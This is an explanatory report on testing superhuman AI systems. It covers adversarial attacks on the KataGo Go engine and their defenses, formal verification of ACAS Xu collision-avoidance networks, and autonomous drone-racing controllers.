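Wang and colleagues knew that this network had weaknesses, because perfect play is out of reach in a game with about 10^172 possible positions. They did not know where the weaknesses were. To find some, they trained an adversary against a copy of KataGo whose weights never changed. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The training worked as follows:

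1. The adversary started as a small network with random weights, so at first it played very badly.
2. It played against the frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to find KataGo's likely replies.
4. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger opponent. These were at first later versions of KataGo, then the mid-2022 network with more and more search.

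In step 3, the adversary predicts KataGo's moves by running a copy of it. The copy was only approximate, since it used KataGo's network without the search, but it was usually good enough. When the researchers let an early version of the adversary simulate KataGo's full search as well, that version won every test game.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It set up positions in which KataGo, playing without search, passed while behind on points. KataGo lost 247 of 250 test games this way. After its last move in these games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent.

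Wang and colleagues then added a handwritten rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost every game. But the rule also stopped KataGo from passing in some positions where any other move loses stones, and another adversary learned to steer it into them.

### The cyclic attack

When the researchers repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, the new adversary learned a different strategy, the cyclic attack. In one example, against KataGo with 1,600 visits, the adversary opened so poorly that KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small square group that any player would consider dead, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. Starting at move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring.

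KataGo had more than a hundred moves to save its stones, and a person with a few months' practice might have found one of the simple moves that would have saved them. After the adversary's move 189, KataGo could no longer prevent the capture of the ring, which decided the game. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

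The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won most games at every level tested. These are its results against the mid-2022 network without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

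The adversary is a bad Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and a public Go server ranked it around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade, after more than 2,300 games. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. No single scale of strength, such as Elo, can represent this cycle.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that other people ran on the server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. People can repeat the attack because it is a general plan rather than an exact sequence of moves. The attacker builds a small group for the engine to surround, surrounds the resulting ring, and makes its capture certain before the engine defends. The attacker also has to hold enough of the rest of the board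 for the capture to decide the game.

The strategy used against KataGo also works against other Go engines. Pelrine used it to beat Leela Zero playing with 100,000 visits. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat either engine.

### Why rings are hard for the network

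Wu proposed an explanation in the comments on an online post, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbors. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone and add them up. This gives the right total if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the counts can travel all the way around and include the same liberties again. After two laps, the network might count six liberties for a ring that has three, and so evaluate it as safe.

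A method that tracked which stones it had already counted would be correct but harder to learn. Wu guessed that large rings of stones in real danger of capture occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of natural games, so training did little to favor the correct method. Wu was a little over 70 percent confident in this explanation.

There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the misjudgments. When Wu edited positions to break the ring while keeping the surrounded stones surrounded, the misjudgments disappeared. Wang and colleagues found a position where changing the color of one stone broke the ring without changing the best moves or shifting the score by more than a point. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, so one of the evaluations had to be wrong, as with the consistency checks in chess.

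Because of this work, a person can now look at a board and predict that a 2022 network will probably misevaluate it. Such predictions became possible only after the adversary had found the failure.

### Three defenses

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three ways of removing the weakness. Two were forms of adversarial training, which adds examples of an attack to the training data so that the network learns the right response. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended network.

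Wu had already begun the first defense in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but retrained adversaries beat KataGo again.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defense. In each round KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

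The third defense was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. A transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board directly, without passing it through the points in between.

The last column of the table gives the computing power used to train each adversary as a share of the power used to train the network it attacked.

| Defense | Adversary | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of compute |
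|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Retrained | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | From the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

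Every adversary in the table used some form of the cyclic attack. Their rings differed in size, position, and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human, since the same defense works against every ring, but what the networks had learned about one kind of ring carried over poorly to others.

The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. When both networks used 4,096 visits, the final network won only 34 percent of its games against the undefended network it started from.

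The 467 percent for the transformer includes the training of the original adversary, which was then retrained to attack the transformer. The retraining alone took about 409 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 73 percent of what the transformer's own training took. The transformer was also a weaker player than KataGo. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, it was just short of superhuman with 32,768 visits. Without any retraining, the original adversary still won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, so convolution cannot be the whole reason for the vulnerability. Wu's point about how rarely rings occur could apply to a transformer too.

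### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found another weakness in the December 2023 network, unrelated to rings. It involves the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

In this attack, KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own for no good reason, and the adversary captures both. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating positions forbids this because it would restore the position from before KataGo added its stone. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, which is usually a large loss for KataGo.

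KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves those rules forbid. Even without superko, the gift would have gained nothing, and a human player would not offer it.

The gift adversary, trained with 6 percent as much computing power as KataGo, won 91 percent of its games against KataGo with 512 visits. More search protected KataGo better against this attack than against the cyclic one. But the gift attack shows that completely fixing the ring problem would still have left KataGo with at least one other serious weakness, which no one would have expected from studying rings.

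### Average case and worst case

Suppose KataGo meets an opponent x with probability p(x) and beats it with probability s(x). Its average-case performance is the sum of p(x) × s(x) over all opponents, and its worst-case performance is the smallest s(x). An opponent that KataGo almost never meets has almost no effect on the average, however often KataGo loses to it.

If KataGo won 99.9 percent of its games against ordinary players and 2.7 percent against the cyclic adversary, and one opponent in 10,000 were the adversary, its overall win rate would be 99.89 percent. A forecast of 99.9 percent would be nearly perfect but would not help anyone predict the attack.

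KataGo's mid-2022 network had trained on more than 56 million games, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had previously exploited either the passing or the ring weakness.

Even forecasts of ordinary results can be wrong when the conditions are unusual. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, starting each with a two-stone advantage. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that most observers expected KataGo to win and would have considered even one win for Shin a success. Shin won 2–1. He won the deciding game in a conventional way, by avoiding complicated fights and protecting his lead from the extra stones. Three games are too few to tell us much about the forecast, and KataGo's narrow loss at a handicap is much less surprising than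 losing 97 percent of games to a beginner.

Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or roughly six years on a single GPU. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised the figure to 10 percent. An earlier version of the adversary won 94 percent of its games at 4,096 visits after about half as much training. Once the attack exists, a strong human player can copy it with almost no additional compute.

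One commenter on the online post doubted whether such a victory counts as beating KataGo. The commenter argued that if someone worked out a trap by querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, it would be debatable whether they had really beaten Carlsen. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but Carlsen would probably stop falling for the trap after a game or two, whereas a network with fixed weights will fall for it indefinitely. An attacker with a copy of the network can also practice against it beforehand. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the network while an attacker is still learning.

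They also propose a test that ignores how an attack was found. A system fails if, at any point, an ordinarily skilled human who took over its decisions without hindsight would reliably do much better. All the defended networks failed, because an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time.

The defenses partly worked. By the end of each round of training, KataGo usually won over 95 percent of its games against the adversary it had trained on. Protecting it against any one fixed adversary took little computing power, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. The separately trained adversary in the table never won more than a few percent of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go engine fully.

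More search also helps. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But adversaries trained against deeper search learned to set traps that required looking further ahead. In games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 at 1,600 visits.

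These measures make attacks harder but don't rule them out. A successful attack proves that KataGo's worst case is at least that bad. Showing that it is no worse would need a different kind of evidence, because a failed attack proves only that one method did not succeed with a given amount of compute.

### Is self-play the cause?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the ring weakness. Several Go engines with this weakness combine convolutional networks with self-play training, but a transformer-based engine had it too, so self-play is the more likely cause. In theory, an idealized form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo's training opponent has the same blind spots as KataGo, so if neither can detect that a ring is in danger, neither will learn to attack one.

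This argument is plausible, but it works by elimination and leaves other possible causes. The researchers tried only one transformer design and do not rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the problem. They also accept that the cause may be deep learning in general. KataGo played nearly a fifth of its training games under their second defense against an opponent quite unlike itself, and it still failed against new kinds of ring, which is some evidence against blaming self-play alone.

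Over the nine rounds, KataGo learned to counter each variant of the attack without learning the general rule. With at least a little search, each new version could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so it had not forgotten them. This does not fit another commenter's suggestion on the post that a network unable to recognize rings in general would learn to treat them as dangerous in one corner, then forget this while learning about the next.

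A direct test would be to train an engine against a varied population of opponents and then attack it with the same amount of computing power. Tseng and colleagues recommend such training methods but did not try them.

### Newer networks

The win rates in this section are for networks from 2022 to 2024. KataGo moved to transformers in 2026. The online analysis service AI Sensei says in its announcement, *Transformers are here*, that the new network is significantly stronger and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This claim is about average-case performance. The published attacks predate the new network, so they do not show how often a current adversary would beat it.

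Some weakness probably remains. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost to a cyclic attack. They also cite another team's hybrid of the two designs, which resisted ring positions better but still misjudged some. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an article based on an interview with Wu, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with. Measuring how much weakness is left would require training a new adversary against the current network.

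## Proving limits on a collision-avoidance network

When an attack on a Go engine fails, a better attack might still succeed. With a much smaller network, a program can sometimes cover every input in a given range and either find a failure or prove there is none. Researchers have tested many such methods on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft.

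### How ACAS Xu chooses a turn

Once a second, ACAS Xu receives the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It then gives one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no avoiding turn is needed. The other four advise a turn to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

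ACAS Xu is one of the ACAS X systems, which engineers designed to improve on TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the aim as fewer midair collisions with as few unnecessary alerts as possible, but gives no results against TCAS or human pilots. The evidence that ACAS Xu is superhuman is therefore much weaker than the evidence for chess and Go engines, and rests mainly on how engineers computed its policy. A program used a probabilistic model of how aircraft move to work out the best advisory for millions of situations, which no pilot could do in flight. But that policy is better than a pilot only if the model resembles real encounters closely enough.

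The model is a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states of an encounter, the advisories available in each, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how a program turns this into a table. It gives every pair of state s and advisory a a score Q(s, a), starting at zero, and repeatedly updates the scores with the rule

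Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, which is negative for near collisions and for alerts. T is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The maximum is the value of the best advisory a′ in the next state, and γ gives later rewards less weight.

For example, suppose a collision scores −1 and an alert to turn scores −0.01. If staying silent leads to a collision 25 percent of the time and turning does so 5 percent of the time, silence scores −0.25 and turning scores −0.06, so the policy is to turn. If the intruder is far enough away that these risks fall to 0.1 percent and zero, silence scores −0.001 and turning scores −0.01, so the policy is to stay silent.

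Julian and Kochenderfer built HorizontalCAS, a simplified public stand-in for ACAS Xu. It has 21.8 million states, and a computer took a few minutes to fill in its table.

### Why researchers replaced the table with networks

The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for the certified computers aboard aircraft. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce its scores, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time until vertical separation is lost (nine values). Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

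Each network has five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs, with 13,305 weights in total. The outputs are scores for the five advisories, and the lowest score is the best.

Compressing the table into networks changes some of the advice. Julian and Kochenderfer also built a stand-in for the version of ACAS X that advises climbs and descents, and its networks chose the same advisory as the table 94.9 percent of the time. Their training method most heavily penalized errors that could change which advisory ranked best.

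A network is also harder to check than a table. A program can check every entry in a table, but a network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds, so there are always untested inputs between the tested ones. Engineers had previously tested such systems on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to prove that a network has no faults.

### Checking every input at once

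To verify a network, someone must first write the desired property as limits on its inputs and outputs. One property that Katz and colleagues wrote covers an intruder straight ahead and approaching. The input limits are a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. The output limit is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The verifier then searches for an input within those limits that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If none exists, the property holds.

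The difficulty comes from the network's units. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is therefore either on and passes its sum along, or off and outputs zero, and the calculation is linear in both cases. Once a verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and a standard method called linear programming can determine whether they have a solution.

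A network with two units is small enough to check by hand. It takes one input x and computes

A = max(0, x)

B = max(0, −x)

y = A + B

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 2 when x is between −1 and 2. There are four cases:

| Unit A | Unit B | Possible x | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| On | Off | 0 to 2 | x | 2 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| On | On | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
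| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

In every case, y is at most 2, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x in the range. If the limit were 1.5, the first case would contain a counterexample, such as x = 1.8.

A quicker method starts with a rough bound. A is at most 2 and B is at most 1, so y is at most 3. This takes no case-splitting, but the bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows A and B to be large at the same time, which no value of x does. Splitting on the sign of x tightens the bound. If x is at least 0, then B is 0 and y is at most 2. If x is at most 0, then A is 0 and y is at most 1. These two cases are enough, and the verifier can discard the others without examining them.

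In the worst case such shortcuts don't help, and each additional unit doubles the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns any logic puzzle of a standard kind into a ReLU network and a property that the network violates exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve all those puzzles quickly, which no known method can do. But Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verifying a network like this, and a verifier will always finish if it has enough time.

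### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex, which delays splitting units into their on and off cases. It starts with trial values that may break some of the rules, including the ReLU rule that a unit's output must equal its sum, or zero if the sum is negative. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds on each unit along the way, which often shows that a unit can only be on or only be off. Splitting about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

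The researchers tested ten properties. Some applied to most of the 45 networks and others to only one. The times are totals for the runs that finished.

| Property | Held | Failed | Ran out of time | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
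| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
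| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network, refuted 36, and ran out of time on 5. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each specify the exact advisory for a whole region of inputs, so anyone who has read the proof can predict the network's output there without running it.

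The two refuted properties failed for different reasons. The researchers eventually judged the violations of property 2 acceptable, which meant the fault lay in the specification. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may not immediately return to "clear of conflict", even when the intruder is distant. The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it.

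Rounding errors could in principle invalidate the proofs. Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It regularly measures the accumulated error and resets its equations if the error grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results.

### From one advisory to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties "only sanity checks", since an aircraft can receive a sensible advisory now and still collide a minute later. Each turn changes the aircraft's position, which changes the next input and perhaps the next advisory. A guarantee against collisions must cover the whole loop, including a model of how aircraft move.

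Julian and Kochenderfer worked forward in time, calculating a set that contains every state an encounter could reach and overestimating where an exact answer was too hard. If the set contains no near collision, none can occur under the assumptions. They proved their simplified systems safe and showed that the method can allow for slow pilot responses and inaccurate sensors. As they let the aircraft maneuver more sharply, the proof eventually failed. A failed proof is hard to interpret, because the near collision may exist only in the overestimate. HorizontalCAS also assumes one fixed speed for each aircraft.

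Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to cover the full range of speeds with the 45 prototype networks, and worked backward from collisions:

1. List every state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Divide these states into small cells by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells.
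2. For each cell, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to points on a grid, run the network on each point, and keep only the states in which it would have given the advisory that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If no earlier states remain, nothing can lead to the cell. If the search arrives at a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

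If the search finds no such path from any cell, a version of the system that rounds its inputs to the grid is safe. If it finds one, the researchers replay it with the original networks, which do not round. If the replay ends without a collision, they make the grid finer and search again.

This method doesn't use the networks' internals, so it would work equally well with larger networks or other designs. It is practical only because the system has so few inputs, since each additional input would multiply the number of grid points.

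Bak and Tran favored the system by assuming that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly. They also checked for collisions only once per second. A collision under such easy conditions is strong evidence of a fault, but a proof of safety under them would not cover an intruder that turns.

### The collisions

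The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was flying at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this.

Another case is more worrying because the system itself causes the collision. The intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the aircraft flew at 114 feet per second and was already clear of the intruder's path. If both had continued straight ahead, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. But the networks advised a right turn when the intruder was about 54,500 feet away, and after 54 seconds of right turns the two aircraft were 254 feet apart.

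In a third case the intruder was flying at only 390 feet per second. Shortly before the collision, the advice switched from weak left to strong right as the intruder's direction passed directly behind the aircraft. At that point the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has barely moved. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

They also ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch averaged 17 collisions, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the altitude difference was changing, the rate was about one in 21 million. The encounters were spread evenly over all speeds and angles, so these rates are not estimates of real-world risk.

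The simulations gave a stable collision rate but missed some of the conditions in which collisions can happen. In the same-altitude collisions they found, the aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882. With a changing altitude difference, the figures were 343 and 964. As with KataGo, a directed search found failures that a low average failure rate did not reveal. A common measure of collision-avoidance systems compares the number of near collisions with and without the system, so a system can do well and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

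### Where safety could be proved

Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's speed limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This time they completed the proof, checking 3.7 million cells in 32 minutes. It covers all headings and all intruder speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded inputs. When the aircraft's speed was between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the search found a collision that occurs when the original networks are used.

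A thousand feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners cruise, so the proof leaves out the speeds at which most drones fly. The restriction to rounded inputs matters less, because engineers could install the rounded version. Bak and Tran expect rounding to reduce performance only slightly. They also proved the rounded system safe at HorizontalCAS's two fixed speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. That proof took about a minute.

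The networks are a research prototype trained on an early version of the table, so these results don't show that the fielded ACAS Xu standard is unsafe, and the proofs don't carry over to it either. The collisions could come from that early table, from the compression, or from the limited range. Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the table itself, so their results don't show which.

### Verification in 2026

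An annual competition tracks the progress of verification tools. Researchers and companies, including some of the competing teams, propose the networks, properties and time limits. The organizers then run the tools, and each tool must prove a property or produce a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 30 sets of problems and 13 participating tools.

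The best tools compute rough bounds and split cases where the bounds are too loose, as in the two-unit example, but they process many cases in parallel on graphics processors. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, each within a 116-second limit. The problems included property 7, which Reluplex had failed to settle, and property 6, which had taken it 50 hours.

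The winning tool on the main track, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 percent). The table shows its results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Weights per network | Typical property | Problems | Solved |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every input in a region gets the same label | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on advisories | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to an image do not change its label | 200 | 61.5% |
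| Networks for computer systems | 33,000–37 million | Prediction errors stay within limits | 194 | 100% |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight changes to an image do not change its label | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the label | 18 | 100% |

The overall share of problems solved somewhat overstates how well the tools perform. Nearly a third of the problems involve the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's share falls to 91 percent. Competitors also vote on which sets count toward the main track. A network's size alone doesn't predict difficulty well, since the winner solved every problem on the largest network but far fewer on the small transformers. Difficulty also depends heavily on how large a range of inputs the property covers. For the image classifiers, the property usually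 covers only tiny changes to one picture, so a proof of it doesn't apply to other pictures.

A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. On the main track, the organizers counted at least one answer as incorrect for eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, which had one. If two tools disagree, a valid counterexample shows which is wrong, but a false proof can go unnoticed when nobody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported only 123. The organizers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

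Large language models are transformers, but the transformers in the competition are very small, with only two or three layers. Their designers also replaced one standard component to make verification easier. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the competition, more than two million times as many as the largest of these transformers, and 13 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Some newer models are several times larger than GPT-3.

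Language models also lack the short list of inputs and the simple definition of failure that ACAS Xu has. No formula defines a harmful answer the way a distance in feet defines a near collision. Researchers worked around this for the sentence classifiers in the competition, one of which detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier labels the list. For each known question, the researchers generated many rewordings and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists. The tools then tried to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. A successful proof covers the classifier's labels inside the box, but not the language model, which may place a new wording of the same question outside it.

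## Safety filters around learned flight controllers

Engineers can get a guarantee about a flight without verifying the network that controls it, by having a second, simpler program check each command before it reaches the motors. This approach matters most when a controller performs very well but nobody can verify it, as with the controllers that fly racing drones.

In first-person-view drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show video from the drone's camera, and steer through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. An autonomous drone has to do the same with its own camera, motion sensors and computer.

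### How Swift learned to race

Swift was the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe its two parts. A perception system estimates the drone's position and speed from camera images and motion sensors. A control network with two layers of 128 units then turns this estimate into a command for thrust and rotation. The researchers trained the control network as follows:

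1. They flew 100 simulated drones at once. The network earned rewards for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view, and lost them for jerky commands and crashes. This stage took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. They flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds in total, while an external motion-capture system recorded its true position.
3. They modeled how the real flights differed from the simulation. Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position varied randomly, while errors in its predicted acceleration were mostly repeatable.
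4. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the network for a fifth as long again.

In simulated tests with realistic aerodynamics or noisy position estimates, Swift completed the track every time, while three other methods that lacked this correction could not complete a lap. A second round of correction changed Swift's lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so 50 seconds of flight data had captured most of what the simulator lacked for that track.

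Three champions then practiced on the track for a week and raced Swift over three laps. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time. It lost four races because it hit the opponent, four because it hit a gate, and only two because it was slower.

### Races in 2025 and 2026

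At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organizers banned external tracking and gave every team the same drone, with a single camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology. Its control network has three layers of 64 units and sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The team trained the network entirely in simulation, varying the simulated drone's physical properties widely so that the real drone's properties would fall within the range it had trained on.

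MonoRace beat three human world champions in a row. It completed two laps of the 11-gate track in 17.18 seconds in the first round and 16.59 seconds in the second, while the fastest human time listed for the tournament was 19.14 seconds. None of its three opponents recorded a time, and MonoRace didn't record one in the final either. The tournament is therefore better evidence of the drone's speed than of its reliability.

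In January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim beat an AI drone by five heats to four in the best-of-nine final of the A2RL Drone Championship. The drone's team, TII Racing from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, had flown the championship's fastest lap, at 12.032 seconds, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let the AI drone take an early lead, flew clean lines, and benefited when it crashed. In the deciding heat, the AI drone hit a gate and could not recover.

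The best autonomous drones of 2022 and 2025 had superhuman lap times on a familiar track. Winning races also requires not crashing, and the evidence that drones outperform humans at that is much more mixed.

Unfamiliar tracks are harder still. In the semifinal of the AI Grand Prix, a 2026 contest between autonomous drones, nobody knew beforehand exactly where the gates would be. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that one team's drone set off at full speed and crashed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time and flew through each cautiously. It finished ninth of fifteen and qualified for the final.

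### What the teams could forecast

Lap times were easy to forecast. Bahnam and colleagues flew each of their networks 100 times in simulation, varying the drone's properties by up to 30 percent, and the average times closely matched those of real flights. Swift's lap times also varied less than the human pilots', who decided lap by lap how hard to push.

Forecasts of crashes were less accurate. In simulation, every MonoRace network succeeded in roughly 90 percent of flights. In reality, the most cautious one succeeded in 88.4 percent of 43 flights, while a much faster one, M17, completed only 5 of 7. Seven flights are too few to prove the simulation wrong, since a network that succeeds 90 percent of the time would crash at least twice in seven flights about 15 percent of the time.

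The cause of M17's crashes is better evidence of a problem with the forecast. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, and the false readings corrupted the drone's estimate of its own position. The simulator did not model errors in these estimates accurately. The team then programmed the drone to detect such readings and replace them with predictions from a model of its motion, and M17 completed its remaining three flights.

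Win rates are harder to forecast than lap times because they also depend on the opponent. Swift's 15 wins in 25 races are consistent with a true win rate from about 40 to 80 percent. The drone had no information about its opponents, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

Engineers knew in advance which conditions were dangerous. In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues warned that Swift could fail if the lighting differed from the lighting in training, and that it had never learned to recover from a crash. After the 2026 final, TII researcher Aaesha Al Shehhi listed similar dangers for a different drone in Khaleej Times: unfamiliar lighting, disturbances from nearby drones, and crashes from which the drone could not recover.

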